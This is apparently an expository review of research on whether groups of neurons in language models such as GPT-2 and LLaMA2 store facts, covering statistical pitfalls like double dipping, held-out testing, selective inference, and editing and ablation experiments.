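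A tuned threshold is less worrying if it is also applied to a good comparison group. In their fine-tuning experiment, Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as significantly changed if its weights changed by at least a set percentage of the largest change. They chose this percentage from ten values between 1% and 10%, using 4% for GPT-2 and 5% for LLaMA2. A lower threshold counts more neurons as changed, so it can only increase the overlap with any group, including the comparison group.

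| Group | Share changed, GPT-2 | Share changed, LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the components | 80.34% | 81.95% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 60.98% | 51.80% |
| Random neurons | 3.19% | 0.59% |

Few of the random neurons passed the threshold, so it can't be so low that it counts most neurons as changed. The gap between the first two rows is less certain, since a different threshold could have made it larger or smaller.

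### A choice of settings that held up on new prompts

Shilov and colleagues also chose settings using their evaluation data, but then checked whether this had mattered. They tried 14 values of the resolution setting $\gamma$, from 0.25 to 2,048, and compared all 16,384 combinations by the share of prompts with at least one community that passed the ablation tests. Their main results use the best combination of six values, as measured on the same 8.9 million prompts they used to report coverage.

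They then repeated the search using only the training prompts, from which they had built the communities. The best six values were the same.

| Number of values | Best combination | Coverage, training prompts | Coverage, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 5.70% | 5.74% |
| 2 | 128, 512 | 8.05% | 8.13% |
| 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 8.98% | 9.03% |
| 6 | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.21% | 10.28% |
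| 14 | All | 10.31% | 10.37% |

Coverage was slightly higher on the held-out prompts than on the training prompts. It should have been lower if the communities or the settings had been fitted to chance patterns in the training prompts.

The choice of $\gamma$ also could not have inflated the result much. A prompt counts as covered if any community explains it, so adding another value of $\gamma$ can never reduce coverage. Using all 14 values, with no selection, gives 10.37%, slightly higher than the figure reported for the chosen six.

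Adding values gives each prompt more communities that might pass by luck. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve this, because communities can pass by luck just as often on new prompts. The relevant comparison is with the shuffled communities, which covered about 3%.

The check also applies only to $\gamma$, not to other choices such as the limits of 0.7 and 0.2 in the ablation tests. The training and held-out prompts came from the same mix of sources, so similar coverage on both doesn't guarantee similar coverage on other kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues say that the communities they find are sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

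### Testing the same neurons on new prompts

The simplest remedy for double dipping is to test a cluster on data that was not used to form it. Researchers can check general settings, such as a probability cut-off, on new facts, but to check the boundary of one fact's cluster, they need new wordings of that fact. With eight wordings, for example, they could form the cluster from four and measure the damage on the other four.

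In biology, splitting the data is harder. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, point out that clusters found in one half of a dataset don't directly define clusters in the other half. If biologists cluster half of their cells, they can label the rest only by using the measurements they want to test.

Neurons don't have this problem because every prompt runs through the same neurons. The closest equivalent in biology is to cluster all the cells by half of their genes and test the clusters on the other half. Neufeld and colleagues (2022) show that this gives valid p-values, but they reject it for their purpose because biologists want to test every gene against the same clusters. Researchers who study neurons rarely need to test each prompt separately, so this objection matters much less to them.

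Held-out wordings have other limits. Using half as many wordings makes the results noisier, so a standard deviation of 5 points would become about 7. If all the wordings contain the word "capital", a cluster that responds only to that word will pass the test on all of them. The intact model may also give the wrong answer to an unusual wording, in which case ablation shows little about where the fact is stored. And if researchers adjust the cluster after seeing the held-out results, those prompts are no longer held out.

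### Random groups chosen in the same way

A matched random group is a fair comparison only if it goes through the same selection as the cluster. Suppose ten clusters each truly lower the answer's probability by 10 points, ten random groups each truly lower it by 3, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 5. On average, the cluster with the largest measured drop will show a drop of 17.7 points. This is 14.7 points more than the average random group's 3, but 7 points more than the best random group's 10.7, which matches the true difference.

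*False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2024) describes ClusterDE, which applies the same idea to an entire procedure. It creates artificial data containing only one cluster, then runs both the clustering and the later tests on that data. For neuronal topology clustering, one could shuffle the connection weights among a fact's knowledge neurons and repeat every step, including the choice of thresholds. If the shuffled version scored about as well as the original, the connections would be adding little.

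The result of comparing clusters with random groups depends on which properties the two share. Random groups that match a cluster in size and layers may still contain neurons with much lower attribution scores. If the cluster outperforms them, this could show only that attribution finds important neurons, not that clustering does.

### Fixed settings and stable clusters

Fixing the settings in advance prevents researchers from choosing the ones that give the best result. But they need some data to find sensible settings. In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's objection to relying only on confirmation: "Where does new knowledge come from?" As a compromise, researchers can explore freely on one set of facts, fix the settings, and then run the test once on another set.

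However, settings may not transfer between models. A persistence of 5 might be high in GPT-2 and low in LLaMA2 because their weights differ in size. This is one argument for a relative cut-off, such as the one Chen and colleagues use. Researchers could also report the results for every setting they tried. If all nine probability cut-offs led to the same conclusion, the choice between them would matter little.

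Researchers can also repeat the analysis to see whether they get similar clusters. Using the same prompts is a weak check because it only reveals randomness in the algorithm, and neuronal topology clustering has none, so it would return the same clusters every time. Rewording the prompts is more informative, but only the list of knowledge neurons could change, since the connection weights would stay the same.

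Wang and colleagues build a statistical test from this kind of agreement. They split the samples in half, cluster each half separately, and calculate a number $d$ for each feature that shows how much it differs between the clusters and in which direction. After making sure that the cluster labels match between the halves, they combine a feature's two numbers into

$$M=\mathrm{sign}(d_1d_2)\,(|d_1|+|d_2|).$$

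A feature with values of 3 and 2.5 gets a score of 5.5, while one with 0.4 and −0.6 gets −1. Features that don't really differ should be equally likely to have positive or negative scores. If 40 features score above 2 and four score below −2, about four of the 40 are probably false positives. In a language model, the samples could be texts and the features neurons, and the test would be used to look for neurons that distinguish one cluster of texts from another.

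A single split can mislead by chance, and it leaves less data for each clustering. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining many random splits. Even a cluster that appears in every split may not function as a unit, because neurons that respond to the same topic could cluster together each time without depending on one another.

### Correcting for the selection

Selective inference lets researchers use all their data and correct the p-value instead. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. A selective p-value is that probability calculated only among the possible datasets that would have led researchers to run the same test.

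Suppose researchers test a group only if removing it lowers the answer's probability by at least 8 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. A group with no true effect would show a drop of at least 8 points 5.5% of the time and at least 10 points 2.3% of the time. If a tested group shows a drop of 10 points, its ordinary p-value is 0.023, but its selective p-value, which counts only groups that reach 8 points, is 0.42. For a drop of 15 points, the selective p-value would be 0.025.

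Clustering requires a more complicated version because the calculation can include only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Gao, Bien and Witten developed such a test for hierarchical clustering. As Wang and colleagues explain, the test assumes that the data follow a bell curve and checks whether two clusters differ overall, not whether they differ on a particular feature. Others have since extended the approach to k-means and to individual features.

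Mizui and colleagues extend it to clusters found after a neural network has compressed the data. Their method requires that the network be trained on separate data and that the noise be normally distributed, with its size and correlations known in advance.

These assumptions matter in practice. Neufeld and colleagues (2022) applied Gao, Bien and Witten's test to the logarithms of simulated gene counts and found too many false positives. Neurons' activations often don't follow a bell curve either; with ReLU, for example, many are exactly zero.

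These tests also need a separate calculation for each clustering algorithm, and they cover hierarchical clustering and k-means but not community detection or selection by persistence. They test whether clusters differ in their measurements, whereas a claim that a cluster stores a fact is about the damage from removing it. Researchers can usually write more prompts, so testing on new prompts is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

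### Does reusing data always inflate error rates?

Rubin argues that reusing data, including double dipping, usually doesn't inflate the false-positive rate that matters. In his view, that rate depends on the claim researchers make. Suppose they test in several European countries whether men and women differ in how much they like ice cream, but report only the result for France. This may mislead people about Europe, but only one test bears on the claim about France, so that claim's false-positive rate is still 5%.

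By the same reasoning, researchers may choose the largest of 100 correlations and test it without a correction, as long as their claim is only about that pair of variables. They need a correction if any one of several significant results would have supported their claim. Rubin also accepts that selective reporting can lead researchers to misinterpret results, and he recommends reporting the results of many different analyses to reduce this risk.

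His argument works for very narrow claims about neurons. If removing a cluster lowers the probability of "Dublin" on a particular prompt, that is true however the researchers found the cluster. But the claim that the cluster stores the fact also covers other wordings of the prompt, and the claim that one clustering method is better than another covers the whole procedure, including the choice of settings.

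The disagreement is partly about which steps to imagine repeating. Rubin imagines testing the same hypothesis on new samples, while the 2026 review by Neufeld and colleagues also considers repeating the selection. The second approach is more useful for judging a method that always reports its best-looking cluster. Rubin's argument also addresses false positives, not effect sizes, so it gives no reason to expect the best of ten groups to show a 17.7-point drop again.

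## Do the groups found so far store facts?

Suppose researchers use one set of prompts to form a group of neurons, then remove the group on another set, and the probability of "Dublin" falls much more than it does when they remove matched random groups. The group matters for the answer, but it may not store the fact. To answer a question, a model also has to identify what the question asks for and turn the relevant information into a word. Removing neurons that do either of these jobs would lower the probability of "Dublin" too.

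### Telling storage from expression

A group stores a fact if it holds the information that links the subject to the object, so the model depends on the group whenever it uses the fact. A group that only helps to express the answer may also help with many other facts, or may help with only one phrasing of the question. Removing the group and testing the model on other questions can distinguish these cases. The table lists the expected results of removing four kinds of group, all of which affect how the model completes "The capital of Ireland is".

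| Test question | Stores the fact | Promotes the word "Dublin" | Responds to the wording | Handles capitals in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ireland's main seat of government is" | Damage | Damage | No damage | Damage |
| "Dublin is the capital of" | Damage | No damage | No damage | Damage |
| "James Joyce was born in" | No damage | Damage | No damage | No damage |
| "The capital of France is" | No damage | No damage | Damage | Damage |

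Real groups may do several of these jobs at once. The second row is less decisive than the others, because a model might store the link from Ireland to Dublin separately from the link from Dublin to Ireland. If a fact has several sets of neurons that can replace one another, removing one set may not worsen the model's answers to any question, so researchers have to remove them all.

Researchers can also test whether a group stores a fact by editing its weights, for example so that the model names Cork as Ireland's capital. If the group stores the fact, the change should carry over to other wordings and to questions that depend on the fact, but not to unrelated questions. Success on the original wording alone is weak evidence, because the edit may just raise the probability of "Cork" enough to override a fact stored elsewhere.

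### What changes when a model learns new facts?

Chen and colleagues, who developed neuronal topology clustering, tested whether training changes the neurons in their degenerate components, which are sets of neurons that can each express a fact. They took 3,334 facts with entries for both 2018 and 2019 and used the 2018 entries to identify the components. In the 2019 entries, they replaced each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as a different political party, so that the model could not already know it. They turned these altered entries into short passages and fine-tuned all of the model's weights on them.

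Their measure of how much a neuron changed combines the relative changes in its input weights and output weights:

$$\Delta P=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta w_{\text{in}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)^2}.$$

If the input weights change by 3% of their length and the output weights by 4%, the combined change is 5%. By this measure, over 80% of the component neurons changed markedly in both GPT-2 and LLaMA2, more than the facts' other knowledge neurons and far more than random neurons. Chen and colleagues conclude that models use these components to learn new facts.

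But 80% is the share of component neurons that changed, which doesn't measure how many of the changed neurons were in components. In LLaMA2, 0.59% of the random neurons changed markedly. If they are typical of the model's 352,000 or so MLP neurons, about 2,100 neurons changed in total. If the components contained 500 neurons, about 410 of them would have changed, so four-fifths of the changed neurons would be outside the components.

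### Is the overlap an artefact?

Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method makes the overlap inevitable. They reply that the clustering step uses the weights from before fine-tuning, and that the size of an update doesn't depend on the size of the original weight. They therefore consider the overlap a discovery about the model rather than a mathematical artefact.

This answers the objection for the clustering step but not for the step before it. The method clusters only neurons with high attribution scores, meaning neurons that are active on the question and affect the answer's probability. Training on a prompt with ordinary gradient descent changes a neuron's output vector in proportion to the neuron's activation, and its input weights in proportion to how much the training loss depends on that activation. So neurons that score highly on a question about Tom Brady's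 team in 2018 should change more than random ones when the model trains on a passage about his team in 2019, whatever their function. Chen and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the updates to each weight, which weakens this connection but doesn't remove it.

The facts' other knowledge neurons are a better comparison because they have high attribution scores too. Far fewer of them changed, so something besides passing the attribution threshold must distinguish the component neurons. It could be their connections, or it could be higher scores, since filtering clusters by the answer's probability favours influential neurons. Comparing neurons with equal attribution scores would help decide between these explanations.

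### Training only the selected neurons

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues froze most of the model and trained only the component neurons. They tested it on the new facts, on paraphrased questions about them, and on the old facts from 2018, which they had first made sure the model knew. The table gives the accuracy for each.

| Model and neurons trained | New facts | New facts, paraphrased | Old facts |
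|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, components | 57.81% | 51.06% | 53.19% |
| GPT-2, other knowledge neurons | 54.71% | 31.91% | 50.08% |
| GPT-2, random neurons | 13.24% | 7.90% | 40.92% |
| GPT-2, all | 62.91% | 56.03% | 18.98% |
| LLaMA2, components | 68.21% | 59.85% | 62.88% |
| LLaMA2, other knowledge neurons | 64.71% | 51.86% | 60.77% |
| LLaMA2, random neurons | 47.98% | 41.04% | 48.04% |
| LLaMA2, all | 69.18% | 59.92% | 35.71% |

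Training only the components taught LLaMA2 nearly as many new facts as full fine-tuning and preserved far more old ones (62.88% compared with 35.71%). But training the other knowledge neurons preserved almost as many (60.77%), so most of this advantage doesn't depend on the clustering. Training an equal number of random neurons preserved only 48.04%, so the advantage doesn't come only from training fewer neurons.

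The comparison may also be unfair to full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate and 50 passes through the data for every method, and the fully fine-tuned model might have forgotten less with a lower learning rate or fewer passes.

The results on paraphrased questions are better evidence that the components store facts. Training the components beat training the other knowledge neurons on these questions by 19 percentage points in GPT-2 and 8 in LLaMA2. The facts learned there were less tied to one wording, as one would expect if the components are a good place to store facts. However, a good place to write a new fact need not be where the model kept the old one, because training might create a new route to the new answer.

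### Questions with errors

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the components help a model cope with faulty input. They replaced or deleted one item in a question, or added a special character, and compared the answer's probability on the faulty and intact questions. The errors made little difference in the unmodified models. When the researchers set the component neurons' activations or connection weights to zero, the answer was roughly 30% to 50% less likely on the faulty question than on the intact one. Suppressing the other knowledge neurons had a smaller effect.

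They then doubled the components' activations or weights for questions that the model had answered incorrectly. This corrected some of the answers, about twice as many as doubling the other knowledge neurons did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few questions were suitable for this test.

These results don't show whether a group stores a fact or only helps express it. Suppose the right answer's score is 6 points above its only rival's on the intact question and 5 points above on the faulty one. The answer's probabilities are then 0.998 and 0.993, so the error hardly matters. Removing a group that adds 4 points to the answer in both cases reduces the leads to 2 and 1, and the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.73. The error now lowers the probability by 17%, although the group's contribution didn't depend on the error. A group that only promotes the answer word would have this effect,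 and doubling its activations could also turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Neurons for multiple-choice questions

Most work on knowledge neurons uses single-word answers. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, extend the attribution method to longer answers by turning each question into a multiple-choice one, which the model has to answer with only the letter of the correct option. They use several prompt templates and shuffle the options, so the same answer may be "A" in one version and "C" in another.

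This design is useful for studying storage because a neuron that simply promotes "Dublin" as the next word gives little direct help when the required reply is "C". But the correct answer is now in the prompt, so the model only needs to recognise it, which may involve different neurons from recalling it.

The method is called query-relevant neuron cluster attribution, or QRNCA. For each question, it computes integrated gradients and keeps the neurons above a threshold. It calls this set a cluster, although no clustering algorithm groups the neurons by similarity or connection. It then multiplies each neuron's score by

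$$\log\frac{|C|}{m+1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $m$ is the number of questions whose clusters contain the neuron. With 100 questions, the factor is 3.9 for a neuron in one cluster, 0.7 for a neuron in 49, and 0 for a neuron in 99. The method also removes "common neurons", which occur in more than a set share of the clusters. Some of these promote option letters or words such as "and" and "the".

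Chen, Dejl and Toni tested Llama-2-7B on 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 questions in six languages. They boosted or suppressed each question's neurons and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affect both kinds of question equally.

| Method | Subjects, boost | Subjects, suppress | Languages, boost | Languages, suppress |
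|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The neurons are clearly selective, but not necessarily for individual facts. A group that processes Japanese would affect Japanese questions much more than French ones even if it stored no facts, which may be why the ratios are so high for languages. Similarly, a group that handles chemistry vocabulary could affect chemistry questions more than those in other subjects. A test of storage would compare a group's effect on each question with its effect on others from the same subject and language.

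The ratios also don't show how large the effects are, since a change of 4% divided by one of 0.1% gives 40. The method gives less weight to neurons that matter for many questions, so some of the selectivity comes from how it chooses neurons.

### Different neurons for different wordings

If a group of neurons stores a fact, attribution should find much the same group however one asks for the fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They identified the knowledge neurons for each wording $q_i$ separately. If $N_i$ is the resulting set of neurons, the consistency score is

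$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{|\{n: n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}|}{|\bigcup_i N_i|}.$$

If three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only one of the eight neurons, neuron 3, appears in more than one set, so the score is 0.125. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as consistent even if only two wordings share it.

They classified facts with low scores as inconsistent and repeated the analysis with three attribution methods. With a fixed threshold, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2 and 77% in LLaMA3 were inconsistent under all three methods. With a threshold chosen to separate consistent from inconsistent facts as clearly as possible, the figures were 53%, 70% and 70%.

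These percentages depend on the chosen threshold, so the scores themselves are more informative. With the original knowledge-neuron method, the reported group averages imply an overall average of about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in LLaMA2 and 0.05 in LLaMA3. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3 averaged only 0.16. The reported difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts is highly significant, but this means little because the facts were divided into those groups by the same scores.

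Some of the inconsistency may come from the attribution method. If two neurons have nearly equal scores, a small change in wording can push either one above or below the threshold. Agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, since all three are variants of integrated gradients.

### Editing the neurons of one wording

Ablation and editing give evidence that doesn't depend only on overlap between lists. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts by setting the weights of their knowledge neurons to zero, using either the neurons for one wording or the combined neurons for all wordings. In these results for LLaMA3, higher scores are better, and the last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

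| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent facts, all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent facts, all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had some effect on that wording and almost none on the others. Erasing the neurons found for all wordings affected every wording but did much more damage to the rest of the model. Replacing old answers with new ones, instead of erasing them, produced a similar pattern.

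This is hard to reconcile with the idea that several sets of neurons can each produce the answer on their own. If the second wording's neurons could do that, they should also produce it for the first wording when the first wording's neurons are erased. The model may instead reach the answer differently for each wording, with any shared information stored elsewhere. However, the score of 0.34 is low, so erasure often failed even on the original wording, which would fit some degree of backup.

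The researchers propose replacing the assumption that neurons belong to facts with query localization, the hypothesis that neurons belong to particular questions and attention selects among them. To test the role of attention, they weakened attention to the token positions that receive the most of it. This lowered the activations of the question's own knowledge neurons and the answer's probability, but changed the activations of other neurons little. This shows that the knowledge neurons depend on attention. But weakening attention may also cut them off from information about the subject, so the result doesn't show that attention chooses between stores of knowledge.

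Results from their improved editing method suggest a less radical conclusion, that even inconsistent facts may have a core of neurons that several wordings share. The method scores each neuron by its average activation score across wordings, minus a penalty for variation. For example, a neuron scoring 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 ranks above one scoring 0.9, 0 and 0, although their averages are equal. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3, erasing the neurons selected this way scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated questions, and raised perplexity by 9%. Testing these neurons on wordings not used to select them would show whether they belong to the fact.

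A successful edit doesn't prove where a fact is stored either. Chen and colleagues cite Hase and others (2023), whose work suggests that the place where a method locates a fact may not be where changes most affect how the model expresses it.

### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

Some critics argue that knowledge neurons capture patterns in how language expresses things, not knowledge. One of their arguments is that the same attribution method also works for grammar, finding one neuron that matters for "this" and "that" and another that matters for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron makes plural words less likely, but it usually doesn't change which of two words is more likely. Suppressing it also lowers the probability of "scattered", which often goes with plural nouns although grammar doesn't require it, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together.

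The comparison with grammar shows that a high attribution score doesn't by itself indicate factual knowledge. This is expected, because the score measures influence on a prediction and can be computed for any prediction. The neurons it finds for facts could still store those facts.

Critics can argue more directly from editing experiments. ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP layer, can make a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, but such edits often don't change the model's answer to the reverse question, such as which country has Rome as its capital. The edit may have changed only how the model completes one kind of sentence, or the model may store the two directions separately, in which case the edit changed real knowledge, but in only one direction.

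### Groups that belong to a relation

Some groups may be specific to a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", and help with every fact of that kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using 12 relations with more than 300 facts each.

For each relation, they collected questions that the model answered correctly and four times as many questions about other relations. For each neuron, they ranked the questions by its average output and measured how consistently those about the chosen relation came first. A perfect neuron would score 1, and a random one about 0.2. They kept the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons. They defined neurons more broadly than usual, counting a gated neuron's two inputs separately and including the outputs of each MLP layer, which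 gives about 836,000 units in the smaller model.

They then set these 3,000 units to zero and tested the model on 50 held-out facts per relation, none of which shared a subject with the facts used to select the units. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. The units can't be specific to the subjects used to find them, because the test didn't include those subjects.

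Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to the relation and not to its entities. But different subjects can have the same object. When 50 landmarks are spread over a handful of continents, the held-out answers will largely be the same as the earlier ones, so some of the neurons may promote words such as "Africa" or "Asia". Disabling the relation's neurons and asking a different kind of question with the same answer would test this. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer distinct answers may depend on fewer neurons. Disabling 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% on questions about which constellation a star belongs to, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after they had disabled 50,000.

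The neurons generalise across wordings. Although the researchers found them with English prompts, removing them usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese as well. By contrast, the knowledge neurons of a single fact can change when an English sentence is altered slightly. The two studies select neurons differently, but one possible explanation is that a model handles the relation in much the same way each time, while the neurons that complete the answer vary.

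### Many neurons, cumulative effects

Removing more of a relation's neurons caused more of its facts to fail. To test whether particular neurons or the group as a whole caused this, Liu and colleagues took the questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. They then restored the top 1,000 and removed only the other 2,000. Across the 12 relations, the model failed on 25 of these 103 questions. The other 78 failures required removing neurons from both parts of the list.

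This is evidence that the neurons matter jointly, but contributions that add up could produce the same result, because accuracy only measures whether the right answer comes first. If the right answer leads by 3 points and each of the two parts of the list contributes 2, it falls behind only when both parts are removed.

Removing the 3,000 neurons also made the model fail on some facts within a relation but not others. Liu and colleagues searched Dolma, a large public collection of text, for documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object. In most relations, the facts the model still recalled appeared more often than the facts it lost. The difference was statistically significant for the larger model (p = 0.03) but not for the smaller one (p = 0.11). Frequent facts may be stored in more places, or the model may just be more confident about them, so the right answer's probability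 can fall further before another answer overtakes it.

Different relations also share neurons. The groups for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and removing the father group lowered accuracy on mothers. Sometimes removing one relation's group improved accuracy on another relation. So a group may be important for one kind of fact without being used only for that kind.

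### Why do so few communities retrieve facts?

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for communities of neurons that repeatedly matter together, then had another language model classify 5,281 communities by their apparent function. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases, 19.5% to suppressing particular words, and only 3.7%, or about 195 communities, to retrieval and computation. This last class also includes arithmetic and copying names from earlier in the text, so fewer than 3.7% of the communities recall facts.

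The method is badly suited to finding a group for a single fact, so its results don't show that facts rarely have such groups. The classification covers only communities that passed the ablation tests on at least ten held-out prompts. If one prompt in a million asks for a certain fact, the nearly nine million held-out prompts will contain about nine that do, so a group specific to that fact would usually be left out even if it passed on all of them. Shilov and colleagues did add about 50,000 quiz questions to the ten million prompts used to build the graph, but such a collection covers many facts, so each one is unlikely to recur often.

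The labels could also hide some groups tied to single facts. The factual recall label requires the answer to vary with the question, so a community that always produces "Dublin" when the text calls for the capital of Ireland wouldn't qualify. It would fit better in the class of common phrases, the largest class, which includes promoting a specific word after related triggers. Shilov and colleagues also warn that the automatic labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

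The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it may find neurons that help express a fact but miss those that retrieved it at an earlier token.

### Facts as intermediate steps

Questions that require two facts avoid some of these problems. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer is "Austin", so neurons that matter for the intermediate step, "Texas", must matter for some reason other than promoting "Texas" as the next word. According to Shilov and colleagues, Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits recovered groups of MLP neurons that support such intermediate steps.

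A group related to Texas may represent the state in general without storing the fact that Dallas is in it. One could test this by removing the group and comparing the model's answers to questions about Dallas with its answers to questions about Texas that don't mention the city. If the group stores only the link between the two, the model should fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas but still name the capital of Texas.
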